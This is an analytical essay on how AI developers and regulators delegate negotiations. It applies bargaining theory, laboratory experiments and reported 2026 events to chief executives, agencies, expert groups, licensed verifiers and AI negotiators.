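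In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each then has to win approval at home. A sceptical legislature can strengthen its negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject a worse deal.

Suppose the authority needs approval from a legislature that rejects any transfer above 7. The usual equal split, a transfer of 8, is now impossible. The developer still gains from any transfer above 6, so the two sides settle on 7, and the public gains 3 instead of 2.

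But if the standard costs the developer 7.5 instead of 6, the two sides can't agree, even though a deal would be worth 2.5 in total. The same thing happens at a cost of 6 if the developer's board must also approve the deal and refuses anything below 7.5. Putnam also warned that a negotiator can sign in good faith and then lose the vote at home.

A vote has two advantages over a private instruction. Legislators often state their positions publicly, and the negotiator can't overrule them. But bargaining for a group can waste much of the gain from a deal. *Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* (2009) models a group, such as a union's members, that elects someone to bargain for it. Conflicts of interest between the group and its representative can cause this waste even if the two bargainers hide nothing from each other.

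### What can a principal achieve through an intermediary?

The best mandate is harder to choose when the delegate knows things the principal doesn't. For example, a legislature might authorise an agency to pay developers for extra audits. The agency knows how useful an audit would be, and the developer knows what it would cost. The legislature knows neither, and it never speaks to the developer.

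Thereze and Vaidya (2026) prove in *Delegated Contracting* that a principal in this position can achieve anything it could by dealing with both sides directly, just by restricting the offers its delegate may make. The result requires the developer to be willing to take part and reveal its costs honestly even after it learns what the agency knows.

This condition arises because the developer can infer the agency's information from its offer. If the agency offers a lot of money for an audit, the developer can tell that the agency thinks the audit is valuable. A mediator who spoke to both sides in confidence could keep the agency's view secret.

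The theorem also shows how to control a delegate who spends too freely. Suppose the benefit the agency sees in an audit and the developer's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. The legislature values the audit at only two thirds of the agency's figure because it has other uses for the money. If the legislature sets no limits, the agency does best by offering half the benefit it sees.

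| Legislature's instruction | Price the agency offers | Legislature's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a fixed price | 2 | 0.33 |
| Pay whatever you like | Half of the benefit, so up to 6 | 0.33 |
| Pay whatever you like up to 3 | Half of the benefit, but never above 3 | 0.42 |

In this example, full discretion is no better for the legislature than the best fixed price. A cap combines the advantages of both. With a cap of 3, the agency offers 3 whenever it sees a benefit above 6. In those cases the audit is worth 6 to the legislature on average, and a buyer with that value should offer 3.

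Thereze and Vaidya prove that, under fairly general conditions, it is best to set a cap of this kind and give the delegate full freedom below it. If the agency can buy different amounts of auditing, the legislature can cap the agency's expected spending. Setting a maximum price for each amount works as well if high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones.

Delegation works less well when the two parties already share ownership of something. Suppose a developer and a public institute jointly own a testing facility, and one of them should take it over. If neither owns more than three quarters and the values they place on it follow the same distribution, a mediator can always transfer the facility to the partner who values it more, without outside money. Thereze and Vaidya prove that no set of rules can guarantee this if one partner makes the offers. A neutral mediator may therefore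 be worth paying for when the parties share control.

### Can principals make failure less costly?

If both sides send delegates who cannot back down, the talks may fail and leave everyone worse off. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines it as a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, regardless of their original strategies.

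In one version, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but replace a real conflict with a simulated one. Suppose a developer and an authority are dividing a surplus of 4, and each can send a tough or a moderate delegate. If both delegates are tough, the case goes to court, where each side pays 1 in legal costs and gains nothing from the judgment. The developer and the authority could agree beforehand to accept a neutral panel's prediction of the judgment instead.

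| Delegates | Payoffs with a real court case | Payoffs with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Both moderate | 2 each | 2 each |
| One tough, one moderate | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Both tough | −1 each | 0 each |

Nobody does worse in any row, and the parties never have to agree on what a fair division would be.

The danger is that a cheaper failure encourages both sides to be tougher. Let *q* be the chance that the other side sends a tough delegate, and *f* the payoff if both are tough. A principal is indifferent between the two types when:

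*2 − q = 3(1 − q) + fq*

So *q* = 1/(2 − *f*). With a real court case, each principal sends a tough delegate one third of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.67. If they keep choosing delegates the same way, the panel raises this payoff to 1.78. But if they respond to failure being less harmful, each sends a tough delegate half of the time, and the expected payoff falls to 1.50, which is less than they would get without the panel.

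DiGiovanni therefore considers what would make a party willing to take part. One candidate is "participation independence", meaning that a party makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to join the scheme. This is hard to verify for human negotiators, because nobody can observe the instructions a board would have given in other circumstances.

DiGiovanni focuses mainly on negotiations between advanced AI systems, which might be able to prove that they follow particular instructions. A designer could also give such a system a surrogate goal, such as protecting a worthless token, and make the system value it slightly more than its real goal. Opponents who wanted to make threats would then target the token, and carrying out the threat would do little real damage.

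Several questions remain open even for AI systems. The existing proofs assume that each party can check how the other would have behaved in different situations, and that both commit at the same time. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

### How do people behave in experiments?

Laboratory bargainers usually reach efficient agreements when they meet face to face, but real negotiations often break down. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) attribute the difference to real principals usually sending agents. When agents did the bargaining in their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially. This is consistent with the theory that delegation causes worthwhile deals to fail, although the rise alone doesn't prove that principals deliberately chose reluctant delegates.

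*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports a clearer departure from the theory in an ultimatum game. Players who made offers through a delegate got a larger share, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because a player making a final offer is already committed to it. Blame may explain it, since Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found in a separate experiment that people punish a principal less for an unfair decision if a delegate made it.

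Players who received offers did worse with a delegate whose instructions the other side couldn't see, although under Katz's argument hidden instructions should have no effect. The players making offers expected the delegate to accept tougher terms, so they offered less. A developer that keeps its lawyer's instructions secret could therefore look weaker than one that negotiates for itself.

Principals don't always use strategic delegation when theory predicts they will. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. Theory predicted that the owners would add a sales bonus to make their managers compete more aggressively. They rarely did, and when only one manager had a bonus, it didn't pay, because the managers didn't respond as the theory assumed.

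#### Electing someone to decide for everyone

Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, tested whether groups can cooperate by electing a delegate. They divided 216 people into groups of nine. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.35 and divided it equally, so a player got back 0.15 tokens for each token contributed. Each player earned 135 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 100 if nobody contributed, but a player who kept everything while the other eight contributed everything earned 220.

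For the first five rounds, all the groups decided individually, and average contributions fell from about 45% to about 15%. Some groups continued this way and were contributing about 1% by round 20. Others could then chat before each round, which raised their contributions sharply at first, but these fell to about 13% by round 20.

In 16 other groups, the members elected a delegate each round to decide how much each of the nine would contribute. Average contributions stayed above 85% throughout the 15 guaranteed rounds, with or without chat. In a single round, a selfish delegate would keep their own tokens and make everyone else contribute. Most delegates did not do this, and voters usually removed those who did.

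| Delegate's decision | Share of all decisions | How often voters re-elected the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes everything | 72.8% | 93.3% |
| Only the delegate contributes nothing | 6.9% | 30% |
| A majority of five contributes nothing, the other four everything | 3.4% | 60% |

Voters could see how much each member had contributed in the first five rounds, and 10 of the 16 groups began by electing their most generous member. It was even more important to avoid electing the least generous members, who as delegates made everyone contribute fully in only 16.7% of their decisions, compared with about 80% for other delegates. The third row shows a different danger, where one delegate openly proposed exploiting four members to keep the support of the other five, and four players agreed.

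These elections don't properly test the theory that principals choose reluctant delegates, although the results seem to contradict it. The elected player decided for everyone and had no opponent to press for better terms. A proper test would need two groups that each chose a negotiator to face the other. The experiment is more relevant to a body that sets one safety level for all its members.

Hamman and colleagues then let each player choose in every round whether to be bound by the elected delegate. A player who stayed out still received an equal share of the fund. Without chat, few players joined, and the groups contributed only 11.4% of their tokens. With chat, contributions rose to 60%. Three of the six groups contributed everything in most rounds, while cooperation collapsed in the other three.

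## Which delegation arrangements are realistic for developers and regulators?

The groups in the election experiment could choose any member as their delegate. Developers and public authorities have a shorter list, which includes chief executives, lawyers, agency heads and elected officials. Bargaining theory and practical experience suggest asking the same five questions about each:

- Can the other side see the mandate? A hidden instruction wins no concessions.
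- Can the principal replace the delegate at will? If so, the other side may wait for the principal to step in.
- Can the delegate commit the principal?
- Does the delegate have the technical knowledge to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one?
- Who can hold the delegate to account if the deal turns out badly?

No delegate is likely to do well on all five. For example, a delegate who is hard to replace can hold out for better terms but is also hard to hold to account.

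### Chief executives in person

Chief executives negotiated the White House accord themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

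Zuckerberg then worked out some principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and sent a draft to the other executives. Huang helped win them over. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

The process took about a week because the people in the room could commit their companies without asking anyone else. Zuckerberg is in an especially strong position, almost a principal negotiating for himself, because he controls most of the votes at Meta and its board can't replace him against his will.

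But the executives used this power to promise very little, and they and the officials described the result differently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that Johnson called it a statement of principles. A company that writes the first draft can leave out anything it would refuse to sign, although nobody has shown that Zuckerberg did so.

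An executive's limits are also hard for outsiders to see. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

Executives can also try to influence whom the other side appoints. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* summarises a Politico report about a call between Zuckerberg and Trump in mid-August. Senior officials were planning a national AI regulator. Zuckerberg told Trump he opposed the plan and urged him to make sure that any appointees shared the president's flexible approach. Politico found that such calls sometimes stall or change the administration's initiatives at the last moment. If a chief executive can reach the president directly, a lower-ranking official has trouble making a convincing threat or promise.

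### Lawyers, policy staff and engineers

In-house lawyers and policy staff handle most routine talks. They know the law and the officials, but their instructions are confidential, they usually need a senior executive's approval to sign, and the company can overrule them the same day. They also tend to know less about the models than the people who build them.

Anthropic's clash with the government in June 2026 suggests that the choice of negotiator can matter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users might be able to trick two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, into ignoring their safeguards (known as "jailbreaking"). The government imposed export controls the next night, and Anthropic took both models offline.

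In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration sources said that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem and didn't know how to talk to this administration. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The Commerce Department then arranged to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini.

The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them after concluding that Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Engineers can show officials whether a jailbreak works, which lawyers usually can't. But the account of Anthropic's mistakes comes mainly from anonymous officials on the other side of the dispute, and Lutnick might have lifted the restrictions just as quickly if Anthropic had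 sent different negotiators.

### Trade bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety practices together, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum has plenty of technical knowledge because its members train the models, but it can't commit those companies to an agreement. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the White House accord, and two of its signatories, xAI and Nvidia, were not among the forum's six members.

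An industry body can have real power over its members if the law grants it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that most American securities brokers have to join. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises its rules. The version under discussion in the administration, which Zuckerberg opposed, would have tested advanced models for security risks before their release.

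Sacks suggested a looser, voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, and Al Bayan reports that Elon Musk supported the idea. A company that disliked such a body's decision could leave. A FINRA for AI could bind its members and would be much easier to hold to account, but it would probably require an act of Congress.

### Safety committees and trusts

A safety committee usually does not take part in the negotiations, but it can affect whether the company complies with the resulting agreement. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, and an attorney general can go to court if the nonprofit breaks the agreement that protects this power.

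The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Shareholders can therefore remove this safeguard, but they could not do so easily or without others noticing.

Neither body would make a good reluctant delegate, because a committee that would readily accept six weeks of outside testing gives the developer's negotiator no excuse to hold out for less. Such a committee is more useful after the deal, as a sign that the developer will comply.

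### Agency heads and the CAISI director

Between April and July 2026, three people led or were chosen to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but dropped him within days.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. NDTV reports that he left less than a week after taking office. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while it was still completing his hiring. An official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, summarising the Washington Post, says the White House forced Burns out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was refusing at the time to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its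 models.

If the Post is right, the case is evidence that principals reject delegates they think are too close to the other side. The White House could reasonably have worried that Burns would go easy on a former employer. But Anthropic had been asking for stricter rules than the administration wanted, so the White House may have feared he would be too tough on the industry.

The administration doesn't seem to object to industry ties, so its objection may have been to Anthropic specifically. Sacks is a technology investor, and Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

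Rejecting Burns also had a drawback, because few people outside the developers have trained frontier models. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director. A developer that reached an informal understanding with one director could hardly count on the next to honour it.

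CAISI's mandate is also hard to determine. CAISI removed the details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, according to Quartz (2026). And the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies.

#### Who speaks for the government?

By June 2026, several senior officials had overlapping roles in AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Lutnick imposing export controls while CAISI held technical meetings. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was holding his own technical meetings and clashing with Bessent over the Treasury's growing role. Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing models, but Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to him.

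Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable before it imposed the controls. If so, approval from one set of officials gave the company little protection from another. A developer has little reason to make concessions in exchange for a promise that other officials can override, even if the official who makes it is sincere.

### Why would a legislature want an agency unlike itself?

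Legislatures usually prefer agencies that share their views, but they sometimes do better with an agency that is stricter or more lenient than they are.

A stricter agency can prevent a developer from exploiting the legislature's sympathy. Suppose a safety test is worth 10 to the public and costs the developer 6 with early preparation or 12 without it. A legislature that cares equally about both sides would excuse an unprepared developer, because 12 is more than 10. The developer expects this, so it never prepares and never runs the test.

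Suppose the legislature delegates the decision to an agency that values the test at 13. The agency would insist on the test even at a cost of 12, so the developer prepares early and pays only 6. The total gain rises from 0 to 4, and the legislature is better off because the agency's preferences differ from its own. Kenneth Rogoff made a similar argument in 1985 for appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than society does.

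A strict agency will sometimes demand a test when it shouldn't. For example, if an unforeseeable accident raises the cost to 12.5, the agency still demands the test, at a net loss of 2.5.

A more lenient agency can be better at getting information. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in its model and can report it or hide it. If it hides the flaw, it faces a 50% chance of being caught and a penalty of 8 if it is, so the expected penalty for hiding is 4. An authority that knew about the flaw could order one of two remedies.

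| Remedy | Benefit to the public | Cost to the developer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delay | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Quick repair | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The legislature would order the full delay if it learned of the flaw. But the developer would rather risk 4 than report the flaw and lose 6, so the legislature would never learn of it. An agency that gives the public's benefit only two thirds of its true weight would see a gain of 0.67 from the delay and 1 from the repair, so it would choose the repair. Reporting would then cost the developer 3, which is less than 4, so the developer would report the flaw and the public would at least get the repair.

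Congress could get the same result without a lenient agency by passing a law that limits the penalties for mistakes developers report themselves. That would be safer, because an agency chosen for its leniency would probably be lenient about everything else too.

Legislators may also want a weak agency so that they can please voters by passing a strict law and please companies by leaving the agency too little money to enforce it.

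### Attorneys general, task forces and legislators

The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI do well on most of the questions. They published their terms, and courts can enforce the agreements they sign. Voters elect them, and the governor can't dismiss them for negotiating firmly. Their main weakness is technical knowledge, and Delaware's attorney general hired an outside adviser for the financial side of the restructuring. They can commit only their own offices, so they can't promise a developer that the state legislature won't pass a new law.

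The White House's Super Intelligence Force has a broader reach but less authority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and his vice chairs are Kupor, Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also attended the meeting where the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines, according to Stan. The force brings together several of the competing officials, which should make it clearer who speaks for the executive. But it can only recommend policy, and the president can overrule it or shut it down at any time.

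Legislators are the only delegates who can offer lasting preemption, and their mandates are unusually visible because they publish bills and vote in public. But no single member can deliver a majority, and few have technical training, although Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

### Expert groups

California tried using outside experts after its first major AI safety bill failed. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut those models down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

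Newsom then asked three scholars to lead what became the Joint California Policy Working Group: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released its final report in June. The report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting incidents and outside assessment of risks, but took no position on any particular bill.

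State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report when he amended his next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The group could not commit anyone to anything. It probably helped because the governor, who could veto the next bill, had chosen its leaders. A bill that followed their advice was more likely to get his signature, so the report gave legislators and developers a better idea of what he would accept.

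But SB 53 was also a much less demanding law. Unlike SB 1047, it requires no outside audits, even though the expert group had seen value in outside assessment. Newsom might have signed a bill like that without any expert advice. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Independence is also hard to guarantee. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto, and Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, had invested in her AI company. An expert with no ties to the industry might have raised fewer doubts but would probably have known less about it. The EU also relied on outside experts, who chaired the groups that drafted its code of practice.

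### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could also delegate the checking of models to private companies. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that AI regulation has two problems. Legislatures can't turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough, and if they leave that job to industry, private companies end up making decisions that voters should control. Their solution works as follows:

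1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numerical, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or general, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and have to show that they can achieve these outcomes.
3. The government requires every company in the market to hire a licensed regulator.
4. Each private regulator decides how to supervise its clients. It might write detailed rules and punish violations, or build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks its AI systems.
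5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcomes and sets rules to protect competition and integrity.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of supervision than the public sector is likely to develop. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer wouldn't have to deal with a different inspector in each. They don't recommend the model for every situation. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

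The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are a narrower version of this idea, since they would assess developers without writing most of the rules.

#### Competing to be lenient

One danger is that developers will hire whichever verifier asks the least of them. Suppose two verifiers share six developers and earn a profit of 1 a year from each. If both are strict, each has three clients and earns 3 a year. A verifier that becomes lenient attracts all six and earns 6 a year until the government notices and withdraws its licence.

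Let *q* be the chance that the government catches a lenient verifier in any given year, and *d* the value that the verifier places today on a dollar of next year's profit. Then:

*value of staying strict = 3/(1 − d)*

*value of being lenient = 6/(1 − d(1 − q))*

Strictness is at least as profitable when *q* is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*.

| Value today of $1 of next year's profit | Chance of being caught each year that keeps the verifier strict |
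|---|---|
| $0.90 | 11% |
| $0.80 | 25% |
| $0.70 | 43% |
| $0.50 | 100% |

A verifier is fairly easy to discipline if it expects to stay in business for decades, and almost impossible if it cares mainly about this year's profit. The example assumes that the rival stays strict, but the strict verifier would lose all its clients and might become lenient too. The government would then have to withdraw both licences, which isn't a very convincing threat when there are only two verifiers, because developers would have nobody to hire.

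The government also has to be able to recognise leniency, which is easier with fraudulent transactions than with rare catastrophes.

There is good evidence that a different way of hiring auditors reduces the problem. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

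If a government assigned AI verifiers at random, developers couldn't choose a lenient one. But good verifiers couldn't win clients from bad ones either, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that competition to produce new methods. As a compromise, the government could let verifiers compete for licences but not for individual clients. Rechecks would probably catch less than they did in Gujarat, because safety is harder to measure than pollution.

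### AI systems as negotiators

A developer or an authority could also use an AI system to negotiate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people should give such a system in *Choose Your Agent*. They recruited 324 people online to play a trading game in groups of three, and analysed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and knew only what the chips were worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline.

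Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could always ignore the help and decide for themselves:

- An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Zhu and colleagues compared the results with an earlier experiment in which groups of people playing without AI achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain.

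| Help available | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 percentage points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 percentage points | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI help. Only the Delegate produced a noticeable improvement, and the evidence for it is moderate (*p* = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons).

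The AI tended to propose larger trades, which created more value. Players with an Advisor asked for its help with only about 55% of their offers. When they did, they changed 29% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with a Coach mostly kept their original offer. Several players who preferred the Advisor said they liked to stay in control, and this seems to have reduced their groups' gains.

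The design may have exaggerated the difference. Players had only 60 seconds per turn and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond, so using the Advisor or the Coach left them less time to think, while the Delegate acted for them. The comparison group also came from an earlier study. Players didn't know when others were using AI, and they might have been more suspicious of the Delegate's offers if they had.

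#### Why public authority is different

These results don't transfer easily to a public authority. In the game, the experimenters told each player exactly what every chip was worth. No official can give an AI system an equally precise value for a safety standard, and choosing that value is a political decision. Trades also took effect immediately, so nobody had to enforce a promise, and the players' gains didn't come at the expense of anyone outside the group.

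Public officials also have legal duties that they can't delegate to an AI. A statute usually assigns a decision to a particular office, and courts and legislators can demand reasons from the officeholder. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear who would be to blame if an AI delegate made a costly mistake. They suggest a "veto window", in which the AI acts by itself unless a person intervenes within a set time, but an official who felt obliged to check every action would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

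There is also a conflict of interest, because the strongest AI models come from the companies that regulators oversee. An agency that used OpenAI's model to negotiate with OpenAI would have to trust that the company hadn't influenced the model's advice and couldn't read the agency's instructions. The agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it might then have a weaker negotiator than the developer.

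An authority could still use AI as an adviser, for example to look for loopholes in a draft or estimate what a test would cost. The experiment suggests that officials would prefer to use AI this way, although AI advice did little to improve the players' results.

### The arrangements compared

Entries in italics are judgements. The others rest on laws, published documents or reported events.

| Arrangement | Can the other side see the mandate? | Can the principal replace the delegate at will? | Can the delegate commit the principal? | Does the delegate have technical knowledge? | Who can hold it to account? |
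|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | *Rarely* | Yes, unless the executive controls the votes | Yes | *Usually good* | Board and shareholders |
| In-house lawyers and policy staff | No | Yes | *Only with approval* | *Limited* | Company management |
| Voluntary trade body | *Partly* | *Slowly, though a member can leave* | No | *High* | Its members |
| Safety committee or trust | Partly | *With difficulty* | *It can block decisions but rarely signs deals* | *Varies* | *The attorney general at OpenAI, shareholders at Anthropic* |
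| Agency head | *Partly* | Yes | *Weakly, since other officials can intervene* | *Varies* | The president and Congress |
| Attorney general | Mostly | No | Only their own office | *Limited, but can hire experts* | Voters and courts |
| White House task force | Partly | Yes | No | *Mixed* | The president |
| Legislator | Mostly | Only at an election | Not alone | *Usually limited* | Voters |
| Expert group | Yes, if it publishes its task | *Yes, at a political cost* | No | *High* | *Whoever appointed it* |
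| Licensed private verifier | *Yes, if the licence terms are public* | *Only for breaking the licence terms* | *Only within its licence* | *Potentially high* | The licensing authority, *but also its clients if they choose it* |
| AI system | *Only if the principal publishes its instructions* | Yes | *Only if a person with authority accepts the result* | *High, but untested in safety talks* | *The official or company that uses it* |

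## What changes when many companies negotiate at once?

Most of the examples so far involve one developer and one authority. But six companies signed the White House accord, and more than 20 signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a larger group, the outcome depends heavily on whose consent the agreement needs.

### The hold-out problem

In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2002) study a regulator that negotiates a single agreement with several firms, all of which must accept it. Their main result, the "toughest firm principle", is that the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

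Suppose developers A, B and C would accept at most nine, seven and three weeks of outside testing, respectively. If all three must agree on the same length, the authority can get at most three weeks, even though A and B would accept more. The table compares this with the most the authority could get in other ways.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, all must agree | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
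| A separate deal with each | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| One standard, two signatures are enough | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| A majority vote that binds everyone | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

Separate deals produce twice as much testing as the unanimous agreement, because C's resistance no longer limits A and B. But the table assumes that each developer's limit doesn't depend on what its rivals do. A might accept nine weeks only if C can't use the extra six weeks to take A's customers.

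The majority vote produces the most testing, but C has to accept seven weeks when it would rather walk away. Only a law, or a body with legal power over its members, can make C accept.

De Vries (2011) notes in *On Coordination of Abatement* that Manzini and Mariotti's model covers the firms' joint target but not how they divide the work. This omission matters for AI because one developer may find outside testing cheap while another may prefer on-site inspectors.

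Unanimity can also slow the talks. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models players who each announce a minimum share before a round of bargaining. Each announcement has some chance of becoming binding. In this model, requiring everyone's vote can cause wasteful delay. If two votes out of three are enough, the other two players can leave out whoever demands too much.

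Negotiating with companies one at a time can still cause delay. In *Collective Holdup*, Iaryczower and Oliveros model a principal, such as a lobbyist trying to pass a bill, who approaches the members of a group one by one. When the principal is willing to pay a lot, giving the members more bargaining power causes delays and leaves them worse off, even though nobody is hiding information. Presumably each member would rather settle late, when its consent is worth more.

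Companies that negotiate as a bloc can gain an advantage by requiring unanimous decisions. *Alliances and Negotiations* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2000) finds that an alliance bargains more aggressively if its members decide unanimously than if they decide by majority. A trade body that needs every developer's approval is therefore likely to be reluctant to make concessions. A regulator that invites the industry to negotiate as a bloc may get a simpler negotiation but a weaker standard.

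### How a minimum number of signatures helps

Requiring fewer signatures creates a different problem, because a company that doesn't sign may still benefit. If four developers agree to enough testing to persuade Congress not to pass a harsh law, the fifth avoids it too.

Brau and Carraro (2009), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, model voluntary agreements among identical firms that compete with each other. If firms that don't sign benefit as much as those that do, nobody signs. If signatories benefit more, all the firms sign, but only if the regulator sets a minimum number of participants.

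A simplified example with five developers shows why. Signing lowers a developer's payoff by 4.5. Each signature makes a harsh law less likely, which raises the payoff of every signatory by 2 and of every other developer by 1.

| Other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

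Each of the five developers wants to sign only if at least three others do, so they may all wait for each other forever. If the agreement takes effect only once four developers sign, signing is no longer risky, because a developer loses nothing if too few others join. If exactly three others sign, a developer's own signature raises its payoff from 0 to 3.5. It also does better by signing if all four others sign, so all five sign.

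If each signature were also worth 2 to outsiders, a developer would always prefer to let the other four sign without it. The authority could require all five signatures, so that each developer would know the agreement failed without it, but that would bring back the hold-out problem. A better approach is to reserve some of the benefit for signatories. Brau and Carraro give the example of British climate agreements, whose signatories received an 80% reduction in an energy levy.

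They also recommend keeping such agreements open to newcomers, because existing signatories may gain by limiting membership. Their model treats all firms as identical, so none is especially tough. With real developers, the minimum participation requirement has to be low enough that one company can't block the agreement.

### Larger groups and reluctant delegates

The obstacles to agreement between two parties also get worse as more parties join. If each party has an independent 80% chance of gaining from a project and any of them can veto it, two parties will approve it 64% of the time and seven will approve it 21% of the time. Payments could compensate the losers, but they also give each party a reason to appoint a reluctant delegate.

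Harstad (2008) found that larger groups may reach a stalemate without side payments and delegate more strategically with them, so cooperation declines either way.

The simplified delegation model from earlier can show the second effect. The project's total value is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 8, and the delegates divide whatever gain they see equally. With *n* parties, a party whose delegate undervalues the project by one more unit gains 1 − 1/*n* whenever the deal goes through, because the others bear most of the cost. If each delegate undervalues the project by *a*, and *A* is the total for all of them, each party stops when:

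*(1 − 1/n)(8 − A) = a*

Since *A* is *n* times *a*, this gives *A* = 8(1 − 1/*n*). The delegates reject every project worth less than *A*.

| Parties | Smallest project value the delegates accept | Share of worthwhile projects they approve | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 1/3 | 1.48 |
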